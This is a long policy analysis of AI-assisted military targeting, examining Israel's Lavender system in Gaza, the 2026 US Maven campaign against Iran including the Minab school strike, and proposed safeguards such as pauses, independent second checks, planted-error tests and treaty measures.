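According to Abraham, the army changed its policy before it relied on the software. After 7 October, it decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. Intelligence staff had been able to investigate a few dozen commanders one by one but could not do this for tens of thousands of people, so the army turned to automation.

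Ben Daniel recounts a similar exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When he heard that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he reportedly told it to bring down buildings anyway. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and could not have killed on this scale without AI. Israel says it has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties.

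If the anecdote is accurate, the software seems less essential than Ben Daniel suggests. A government willing to bomb without approved targets could have used the same aircraft and bombs without Lavender. It might have had more trouble getting officers and lawyers to cooperate, and Ben Daniel argues that AI made the bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

Several of the reported policies would kill civilians even if the army chose its targets slowly. Sources said the army was willing to kill more than 100 civilians to kill one senior commander. On 17 October 2023, it reportedly authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade. A paramedic at the scene counted between 50 and 70 casualties on the first day. Staff still assessed the results of strikes on senior commanders, and one source said only such targets were worth an intelligence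 officer's time. So the army accepted some of the highest expected death tolls in the cases it checked most carefully.

An officer said that the army used unguided bombs on junior suspects because it did not want to waste expensive ones, which were in short supply, on unimportant people. American intelligence reportedly estimated that about 45 per cent of the munitions the Israeli air force used in Gaza were unguided. The military told the *Guardian* that a "clear majority" were precision-guided, but the American estimate would put the share at about 55 per cent, which is a narrow majority.

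Other policies did speed up targeting. The fixed casualty limit saved time because nobody had to weigh each case. The army also bombed suspects at home, partly because its software could easily link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Lucy Suchman, writing about the earlier investigation of Gospel, describes looser rules on what forces could bomb and looser limits on civilian deaths. Comparing this war with earlier ones therefore shows the combined effects of faster targeting and more permissive rules.

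One way to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the rules is to ask which strikes a reviewer with more time would have stopped under the same rules. The reviewer might have found that the targeted man was not a member of Hamas, that he had left the house, or that the house held more civilians than the limit allowed. But if he was a member and was at home with 15 relatives, the reported rules allowed the strike however long the reviewer spent checking.

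Suppose, using invented proportions, that out of 100 strikes, ten hit men who are not members, ten hit houses the target has left, and five unknowingly exceed the casualty limit. The other 75 are within the rules, and every strike kills six civilians. Unlimited review time could stop only the 25 strikes outside the rules, saving at most 150 of the 600 lives. A rule against bombing junior members in houses with civilians inside could save nearly all 600, even with quick approvals, if the civilians were counted correctly. The real proportions would show how much of the harm came from the lack of checking.

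When army staff tested Lavender by examining its selections by hand, they found that about one in ten was wrong, which gives a rough estimate of how often it misidentified people. In a thousand nominations, a similar examination would have removed about 100 people, whereas the quick check would have removed only the women among those 100. This is the best evidence in the reports that a shorter check let wrong nominations through while the rules stayed the same.

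The reports are weaker evidence that the army had no time for longer checks. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent 12 minutes on each of the 37,000 people in just over a week. The old investigations probably took much longer than 12 minutes, and the analysts would have had to leave other work. But one source defended the quick approvals by saying that junior militants were not worth the staff time, which is a judgement about priorities.

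In another defence, B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Grief and anger could have made a manual process worse. But if the machine made killing feel easier, officers may also have been less inclined to look for reasons to stop.

Casualty figures don't show how much the speed of targeting contributed to the deaths. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. UN figures for the first month of the war show that 6,120 of the dead, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. The family figures fit the reports of strikes on homes, but they would look much the same whether officers had considered each strike for 20 seconds or a day before approving it.

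Investigators would need to know the following about each strike:

- the person's score and the score required that day
- how long each reviewer had the file open, and which evidence they looked at
- the casualty limit, the estimate and the number of people who actually died
- when someone last confirmed the target's location, and when the crew released the bomb

They would also need the nominations that reviewers rejected and the strikes that commanders cancelled, with the reasons. The timing of two later changes could also help. Sources said that the army lowered its casualty limit and, partly under American pressure, stopped mass-producing junior targets. If the army lowered the limit first, and deaths per strike fell before target production slowed, that would suggest that the higher limit had caused much of the harm.

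Some of this information may never have existed, because the army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects. Investigators might fill part of that gap by matching strike locations with the Health Ministry's records.

### Chances to call off a strike

The officers' accounts support the critics most strongly on monitoring. In one case, officers understood that a man was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were in the building.

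Officers had seven hours to cancel this strike, but nobody confirmed that the man was still there. A source said that officers sometimes checked a target's location again and sometimes accepted a sighting from the past few hours. A faster strike might have spared the two families if they arrived after eight, but it would probably have killed the man's own family. Checking his location again before the bombing could have protected all three families.

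One officer said that when an attack did not go ahead, staff moved on to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting. With a list that long, the army would have lost little by cancelling an attack whenever it was unsure who was inside a house. But the long list, and superiors shouting for more targets, also gave officers little reason to spend time finding out.

There is much less evidence that people were unable to intervene. An officer in *NAZA* said that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its normal life, with a man talking to his wife or a baby crying, and then gave clearance to bomb them. When asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." By his own account, he had noticed the civilians and his clearance was part of the decision. If he had refused, the strike might have stopped, or a superior might have asked someone else. Either way,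 a lack of time to learn who was there does not explain why he approved these strikes.

Headquarters could presumably call off a crew by radio only until the crew released an unguided bomb. That limit existed before Lavender. In July 2014, an Israeli strike killed eight members of the Kaware family in Khan Younis. BuzzFeed News' *Israel Says Death Of Eight Members Of The Kaware Family* quotes an Israeli officer who said the military had warned the family, filmed them leaving and believed the house was empty. Up to four of them were on the roof when the missile hit. A senior air force officer told the newspaper *Haaretz* that nothing could be done because the munition was already in the air.

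## What the 2026 campaign against Iran shows

In the war with Iran, American officials publicized the speed of their targeting and credited much of it to software, whereas the Israeli military disputes much of what its officers said about fast targeting in Gaza. Operation Epic Fury, the American part of a joint campaign with Israel, began on 28 February 2026. That morning a strike destroyed much of a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, and critics of AI-assisted targeting have cited the strike since.

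### Thirteen thousand targets

Bloomberg Government reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, gave Congress a similar figure in May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

The first day was by far the busiest. The average over the month was about 430 targets a day, or one every three minutes and 20 seconds, almost exactly the rate the Israeli military gave for the first 35 days in Gaza. Woodcock and Dorsey's figure of 5,000 targets in 96 hours doesn't fit these totals unless it includes something else, such as Israeli strikes.

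The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combined radar signals, images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which cites a talk by Stanley, the system also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack and with which munitions. In a Palantir video described by ABC17 News, Stanley said staff used to need eight or nine systems for such work. The ICRC is worried about this kind of merging.

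Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that synchronising targeting in the region now takes hours instead of weeks. The figure of seconds can therefore apply to only some of the steps, and he didn't specify whether a person's check of the target was one of them.

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was reportedly part of Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, when forces hit about 1,000 targets. If both figures are right and describe the same list, people cannot have rejected many suggestions. The figures seem more likely to describe different things. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

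The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed Maven's output. The number of Maven users increased fourfold to more than 50,000, but they range from operators in the field to the President, and many probably never check a target. Stanley mentions "hundreds" of people using the platform at once. If 300 people had reviewed targets around the clock on the first day, they could have spent an average of about seven hours on each of the 1,000 targets. Twenty people could have spent 29 minutes on each. These estimates exclude any checks made before the war.

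Stanley wrote that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people". This helps the critics because it implies that forces can now strike more targets without a matching increase in staff, which is the second premise of the argument from speed. Daily data consumption also grew eightfold while the number of users grew fourfold, so the average user received twice as much data. However, some of the saved labour was presumably copying data between screens, and removing that work does not make civilians less safe.

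### The school and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A legal analysis in Just Security explains that those buildings were lawful targets. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons. The Associated Press (2026) says only that at least one American missile did. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk striking the naval base next door, and Iran has no Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran but by June said that "mistakes are made."

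Estimates of the death toll vary. Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards, according to the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). In March, Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. By July, a CNN report on the website of television station KEYT cited Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults dead, or 182 people. The figure of 168 seems to have started as the total and later become the number of children, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

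The prosecutor in Minab later gave a final count of 156. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports called theirs a girls' school.

Almost all of these figures come from Iranian officials or state media, and in July there was still no public list of names. The prosecutor's count is probably the best available, since it is the most detailed. It is also lower than the figure Iranian state media had published, so he doesn't appear to have inflated it.

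### What the investigations have found

The main explanation for the strike on the school has hardly changed since March. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, had labelled the school a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. The agency's database still listed the building as part of the naval compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

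Later reports addressed why nobody had corrected the record. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, writes that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. Three people told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The target-development software itself displayed those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

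Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, an official told CNN. The official said the delay since then was due to further investigation, which was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished its report months earlier but would withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. According to Crust News, the unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI.

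Some of these findings are better supported than others. Several news organisations have confirmed with officials, most of them unnamed, that the record was outdated. The claim about ignored warnings comes from three anonymous people. The finding about AI comes from a second-hand description of a document that the public hasn't seen.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

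Carelessness alone is generally not enough for a war crime. An officer who read a warning that the intelligence was years old and approved the strike anyway may have been reckless. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of files and staff had stopped noticing it, whoever ran the headquarters is more at fault. It is easier to support the claim Human Rights Watch made in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

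### Whether AI chose the school

No public evidence shows that AI nominated the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label is enough to explain why it was on the list. Officials told the *New York Times* that the strike probably reflected a common human error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. But officials may prefer to blame a database rather than AI software that their forces depend on every day.

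The reported finding of "overreliance on AI" can be true even if a person created the entry. Maven might have shown the building with coordinates, a suggested missile and a place in the queue, and an officer might have assumed that somebody had checked it recently. This would be automation bias, even though the software had only passed on an old mistake. But the phrase could also mean that the software ranked the building highly, or that staff used the software instead of an image analyst. In either case, AI would have contributed more to the error.

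### The check that could have caught the error

Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor, and a fair amount of public information showed there was a school on the site. Reviewers who saw only the old file had little reason to doubt it. To spot the changes, someone would have had to compare recent images with older ones, and Semafor could not establish whether anyone had requested that comparison.

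The comparison would not have needed a large staff. Assuming 15 minutes per target, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. If one record in five was old enough to trigger a warning, five analysts could have re-checked those in a day. The United States chose when to start the war, so the analysts could have done this in the preceding week. Planners may have had good reasons to attack that morning, when the strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, but those reasons don't explain why nobody looked at newer pictures beforehand.

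Defenders of fast software can also cite this case. A program can compare two images of each target on the list and flag a new wall. Connecting the analyst's note to the target file would have required no extra reviewers. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close gaps like these. If the software was displaying warnings about old intelligence, it was evidently doing some of this work already, but it let people approve the target without responding to the warnings.

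A final check of the school before impact might have saved the children too, since lessons were under way and some Tomahawks take more than an hour and a half to arrive. But staff who believed the building was a naval office had little reason to watch it for children. There is no public evidence that anyone noticed the mistake before the missile hit but ran out of time to stop it.

### What Congress heard

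According to Oliverio, five witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. The witnesses at the 16 September 2026 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

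Feldstein told O'Connor in November that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region at the time, nearly nine months after the war began. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

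None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the other side's answers come from statements made elsewhere. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Pete Hegseth told senators at the end of April, "We absolutely have to stay ahead", and listed targeting cycles among the things that AI improves. Stanley wrote that Maven's engineers had watched analysts at work to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Neither explained how a reviewer would act on doubts about a target.

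Congress knows little about this. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have a detailed enough view to know whether a person always approves strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added, in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. His colleague Rob Wittman was confident that a person always does. Even if Wittman is right, that doesn't address the witnesses' doubt that such approval is enough.

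### Speed, old data and staff cuts

The mistake began with the outdated record, which had been wrong for about ten years. For most of that time, nobody was under pressure to work quickly. A staff using paper files could also have bombed the school, and American forces made comparable mistakes long before Maven.

Speed could explain why the mistake went uncorrected until February. The main evidence is that the sources mentioned "expediency" and that the first day's target list was so long. Staff with fewer targets would plausibly have taken the warnings more seriously. But even when people have plenty of time, they ignore the kinds of warnings that have usually turned out to be unimportant.

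A third explanation is that Hegseth had removed people whose job was to protect civilians. Wyoming Public Media reported that he dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. In his resolution to impeach Hegseth, Representative Thomas Massie notes that the strike came after Hegseth moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements. The order of events fits this explanation, but there is no evidence that the office's former staff would have examined this building or made others heed the warnings.

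All three explanations could be true at once. In the earlier formula for wrongful approvals, old data raises the error rate, while haste and missing specialists raise the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 1,000 targets include ten with badly outdated records, and reviewers miss eight of them. Updating half of those records in advance would cut wrongful strikes from eight to four. Reviewing the old records well enough to miss only four of the ten would have the same effect.

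On present evidence, the Minab strike mainly supports the explanation that old data was to blame. It also gives some support to the argument about speed, because officials reportedly skipped a quick check under pressure they had largely put on themselves. The case for blaming staff cuts is weaker so far, though it may well prove right. The strike does not support the claim that people noticed a problem but could no longer intervene.

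A single strike also can't show how often such mistakes happened. The Arms Control Association recounts that the White House claimed all the targets were legitimate military ones, while the *New York Times* and other media reported that strikes had destroyed civilian facilities. If only 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 places, and most would have attracted far less attention than a school full of children.

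### What disclosure would settle

The Pentagon's report should at least explain what its investigators meant by overreliance on AI. Maven's records could show more specific details, such as when the school entered the target list, whether the software ranked it, who saw the warnings and how long each reviewer had the file open.

Data on many targets would be more useful than a complete account of one. The Pentagon could count how many records carried a warning, how many of those records staff re-verified, and how many targets they removed as a result. If staff had re-verified 90 per cent of old records in the autumn and 10 per cent in the last week before the war, haste would be the obvious explanation. If they had ignored most warnings for years, the problem would be older than the campaign. A fall in re-verification right after Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-protection office would suggest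 that the cuts contributed.

The error rate on the first day could also be compared with the rate later in the month, when forces struck fewer than half as many targets a day. A higher rate on the first day would suggest that pace mattered, provided the targets were of similar kinds and the records on them were of similar age.

Politicians have asked for some of this information. More than 120 House Democrats asked what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. In June, senators drafted an annual defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details of the strike on a girls' school (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November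 2026) sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

The Pentagon has been less open than in earlier wars. It held eight press briefings in nearly six weeks of bombing, against 40 in the first five weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. But it has released investigations of this kind before. A 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, described in Just Security, drew on more than 200 investigations into civilian harm that Central Command had disclosed after freedom-of-information requests.

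Publication may still leave AI's role unclear. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. If Maven kept no better records of the Iran campaign, investigators would have to rely on the officers' memories.

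## Whether slower steps, limits or design can restore the ability to stop an attack

Once an unlawful attack has passed review, someone has to notice the problem, be able to order a stop and get the order through in time. The chance of success is the product of three chances, each counted only among the cases that got past the step before:

chance of stopping = chance of noticing × chance of being able to order a stop × chance that the order arrives in time

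In an invented example, a headquarters notices 20 per cent of the problems that should stop an attack, can order a stop in 90 per cent of those cases, and gets the order through in time in 80 per cent of those. It will stop about 14 per cent of the attacks it should. Buying bombs that crews can always divert would raise that to 18 per cent, while keeping the old bombs and noticing three times as many problems would raise it to 43 per cent. A force should therefore start by improving whatever it does worst. In the reports from Gaza and Minab, that was mostly noticing problems, because nobody had looked again at the house or the school.

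Slower steps, limits or design changes would have done little to stop the officer in *NAZA* who said he heard families at home and approved the strikes anyway.

### Pauses and limits on pace

The ICRC recommends that forces using decision-support systems consider tactical patience, but it doesn't specify at which points they should slow down. A pause mainly improves monitoring, and only if somebody uses the time to check. In Gaza, nobody reportedly checked again in the seven hours between a sighting and a strike, and by then two other families were in the building. In 1999, NATO's planners used their 20-minute suspension to send a slower aircraft for a closer look at the convoy. A planned pause is therefore probably most useful just before the intervention window closes, with a named person responsible for confirming what the target is and who is there.

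The military disadvantage of a pause depends on the target. Waiting an hour makes almost no difference to a strike on the ammunition warehouse, but the force may lose its chance to hit a rocket launcher. A force could make the pause automatic for buildings and let an officer waive it for anything about to move or fire. It would have to record the waivers, or hurried staff would soon waive the pause for every target.

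A limit on nominations per reviewer allows more time for every case, whereas a pause allows more time for only one. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, twelve reviewers working ten hours can handle 240 nominations a day. If the software proposes 600, the other 360 have to wait. Commanders would presumably drop the least valuable targets first. One of the Israeli sources defended quick approvals by saying that junior militants weren't worth the staff time. But a commander who thinks a man isn't worth half an hour of an analyst's time will struggle to argue that killing him justifies the deaths of his family. Some minor targets, such as military lorries, may matter a great deal in large numbers, but an analyst can usually recognise a military lorry in much less than 30 minutes.

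A unit can easily get around a limit by counting untrained people as reviewers, or by letting the software decide which 240 nominations a person sees.

Limits also shorten queues by proportionally more than they cut the caseload. By the formula used earlier for missile operators, if an officer spends 12 minutes on an average case and is busy 90 per cent of the time, a new case waits 108 minutes. At 70 per cent, the wait is 28 minutes, so taking on about a fifth fewer cases cuts the wait by about three-quarters. The main experimental support for limits comes from the study of missile operators. Nobody has published a similar test with targeting staff reviewing nominations, so any particular limit would be partly a guess.

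Some delays can be removed without slowing anything down. In the office-block example, the warning about the school waited 12 minutes in an inbox while two officers approved about one strike a minute between them. If the software had put warnings about civilians ahead of new nominations, one of the officers would probably have finished a case and opened the message in about a minute, and headquarters had 70 seconds to spare.

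### A second check that can disagree

The cross-checking the ICRC recommends improves monitoring if the second check is independent of the first. The second reviewer shouldn't see the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict, and needs at least one source that doesn't come from the same record. Using another program for the second check won't necessarily make it independent. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems build on one another, an error in one can spread through the whole process. A second program using the same database would also have identified the school in Minab as part of a naval compound.

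Checking every target twice would double the work. It would take less work to recheck every target that rests on an old record and a random tenth of the others. With 600 nominations a day, a fifth of them resting on old records, that makes 168 second checks. At 12 minutes each, these take about 34 hours of work, so a team of twelve would need three or four more people.

Decent evidence suggests that careful second reviews find mistakes. Israeli staff who checked a sample of Lavender's selections by hand found about one in ten wrong, and the crew of a frigate near the Vincennes correctly assessed the aircraft that the Vincennes shot down. But a reviewer who finds a mistake also needs the power to hold up the attack. Under the American procedure, an unfavourable reply from the intelligence agencies doesn't bind the commander. A force could leave the final decision with the commander but suspend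 the strike until he or she has settled any unresolved disagreement in writing. This would add some ability to intervene.

### Displays that show what is missing

The ICRC says developers should build displays that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output. It wants users to understand how inputs led to the result, how much weight each dataset carried and how current the data is. On such a display, the analyst would see that the warehouse's high score rests on night deliveries, that the newest picture is nine days old and that nobody has photographed the place by day, so she would know what to ask for. If her challenge also puts the nomination on hold, the display helps her intervene as well as notice a problem.

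Showing a score of 95 per cent is informative only if about 95 of every 100 nominations with that score are right. The ICRC points out that training data can quickly become less useful once a war begins, because the parties change how they behave. If a new curfew forces every food wholesaler to deliver at night, the software may still show 95 per cent while being right far less often. The age of the data and the gaps in it are probably safer to display, since they remain accurate when the enemy adapts.

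Displaying warnings may not be enough to stop an attack. At Minab, the software reportedly showed warnings about old intelligence, and people approved the target anyway. A stronger measure would be a lock that keeps a target with an old record from being sent for approval until someone attaches a newer picture or a named officer accepts the risk. Before a planned campaign, this would take a few analysts a few days. Artillery crews under fire would need an override, but if they used it 95 per cent of the time, the lock would be no more effective than a warning.

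### Weapons that people can still turn away

The ICRC's legal argument for choosing a weapon that people can interrupt, where feasible, is about prevention. If a crew can redirect a bomb until shortly before impact, they can intervene during most of the bomb's flight.

The best evidence that an attack can be stopped after launch is the NATO pilot who noticed a church and steered his weapon into the woods. Woods happened to be nearby, but over a city, planners would have to choose a place beforehand where a diverted bomb could explode harmlessly, and sometimes there won't be one. Steerable weapons also tend to cost more than unguided bombs and shells, and the aircraft launching them may have to stay within reach of enemy air defences.

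Designers of remotely controlled weapons face a harder choice about what the weapon should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off the attack, it is safer for civilians, but the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming won't protect the target, but the operator can no longer stop the attack. A force could reasonably choose differently for a warship at sea than for a building in a town.

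Being able to divert a weapon does not protect anyone if the people controlling it still think the target is military, as at Minab.

### Records, planted mistakes and tests of the whole team

Records of review time and rejection rates can show that the other safeguards have stopped working, though they don't stop attacks themselves. They are easy to collect, since software can log when someone opens and closes a file. The ICRC recommends reviews after attacks to examine how people responded to the system's outputs, and these records would be useful there.

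Review times and rejection rates can be misleading. A reviewer can leave a file open for half an hour while doing something else. A rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers approve targets with little scrutiny.

A targeting staff could estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by planting some. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fictitious images of weapons into baggage scans. The staff could mix 50 invented nominations, each with a discoverable flaw, into 1,000 real ones. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their detection rate is 60 per cent. If they also reject 24 real nominations that prove to be wrong, then about 40 of the real nominations were probably wrong, and reviewers missed about 16. This assumes that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The planted cases would also make mistakes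 less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. Someone could attack a planted target, so the files must describe places that don't exist and the software must delete them when the review ends.

Commanders have a reason to dislike records of how many mistakes reviewers miss. If a commander's own log shows that reviewers miss 40 per cent of mistakes, he can't later claim he didn't know this.

Legal reviews could catch some of this before a system enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says states reviewing decision-support systems must consider users' habits, such as automation bias, along with the technology. That seems right, because whether a program that is wrong one time in ten is tolerable may depend on how many of its mistakes reviewers catch.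 Testing the program alone therefore can't settle whether a force can use it lawfully.

Such a test could also help set a limit on pace, which is otherwise hard to do. If trials show that reviewers catch 90 per cent of planted mistakes at five nominations an hour and 50 per cent at thirty, the lawyers could approve the system for up to five an hour. The ICRC wants developers to test again when the intended use changes, and a jump from 60 nominations a day to 600 ought to count as such a change. The Patriot accidents show the danger of crews using a system in conditions its designers did not prepare for.

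The trials would require time and the loan of trained staff, which would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's push for rapid fielding. States also review their own weapons and rarely publish the results, so outsiders would have to take the findings on trust.

### A halt until there are rules

Article 36 wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place, and Human Rights Watch has proposed a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions. The rules Article 36 wants would prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. They would also recognise a right to keep one's personal data out of these systems. It is hard to imagine a man in Gaza asserting that right against the Israeli army. A telephone or cloud company could assert it for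 him by refusing to hand over his data, and Article 36 wants companies to be required to protect personal data.

A halt could restore people's ability to monitor, intervene in or prevent attacks only indirectly, by reducing the number of nominations so that reviewers have more time. There is some reason to think it would reduce them, since Israeli intelligence staff could not investigate tens of thousands of junior members by hand. But if the reported cabinet exchange is accurate, Israel's government was prepared to bring down buildings without any approved targets, and a ban on software wouldn't have restrained it.

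Giving up the software means losing whatever protection it gives civilians. Article 36's proposal could leave some of that protection in place, because it concerns systems that generate, identify or recommend targets. A program that warns of a school near a target does none of those things and could stay in use. Programs that find things in images are harder to classify, since the same detector might be used to recommend a lorry for attack or to flag an ambulance.

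The ICRC prefers narrower exclusions. It says forces should first ask whether to use such a tool for a given task at all. It would keep decision-support systems out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and would not allow their use to supply target profiles to weapons that attack people autonomously. One could extend the list to software that scores individuals as suspected fighters. The case for halting that use looks considerably stronger than the case for halting software that finds artillery, because the scores reportedly rested partly on phones that had changed hands, and checking a score properly takes a long investigation.

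### Whether a force that slows down alone will lose

The main objection to most of these remedies is that the enemy may not adopt them. A force that takes an hour over a target its opponent would hit in five minutes may lose guns, soldiers and eventually the war. The civilians it was trying to protect could then end up ruled by the less scrupulous side. Agreements to slow down together would also be hard to police, because inspectors who can count missiles can't see whether an officer in a foreign headquarters spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes reviewing a target.

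Part of the answer is that most planned strikes aren't races. A warehouse, a bridge or a headquarters building stays where it is. Approved targets are often not what limits an air campaign either:

strikes a day = approved targets or available weapons, whichever is smaller

If aircraft can deliver only 200 bombs a day, approving 600 targets allows no more strikes than approving 240. The longer list gives the commander more choice, which has some value, but much less than a proportionate increase in strikes would.

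Critics also reply that mistakes harm the attacker. A bomb on the food wholesaler leaves the enemy's shells intact, and hasty Patriot crews killed allied airmen. The ICRC adds that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. This reply is true but weak. In the earlier table, the force with hurried reviewers made 30 wrongful approvals a day. If it rejected no lawful targets, it approved 570 altogether, so about 5 per cent of its strikes were wasted. A general who cared only about winning might well accept that in exchange for ten times as many strikes. The law forbids him to, and a state must take precautions even if its enemy ignores them.

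The objection is also much stronger against some remedies than others. Sorting an inbox, logging review times, showing the age of a picture and updating old records before a war barely affect the pace of fighting. Limits on nominations and a general moratorium do affect it, and the objection to them is strong in an artillery duel. It is weak against rechecking a list of buildings in the week before an attack whose date the attacker has chosen.

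### What states have accepted

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the American rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area they intended must break off or ask for further input. But the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed out, so it doesn't limit how fast officers approve what Maven shows them.

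Britain's Project ASGARD includes decision support, but it is a programme to make targeting faster, not a rule about how to use that speed. Its promoters promise a much shorter targeting cycle. That promise would be easier to judge if they also said how much time is reserved for a person to check the target.

A voluntary text from the February 2026 REAIM summit on responsible military AI covers military AI generally, so it applies to decision-support systems. Only 35 of about 80 states signed it, and the United States and China were not among them.

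The most detailed measures come from the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of governmental experts, includes several of the remedies above in some form. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also provide understandable interfaces, reduce automation bias as much as possible, and ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone without an antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could satisfy the measure with a timer that destroys or neutralises it. The draft would separately have restricted these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

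Hardly any of this would apply to AI-assisted targeting, because the draft covers only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. An officer who approves a nominated target after 20 seconds has intervened, so the draft would not cover the attack, however little he checked.

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), with the support of 128 countries (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Shortly before, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the diplomats to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets. The report was weaker than many governments wanted. In an automatic transcript of a later meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria's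 delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

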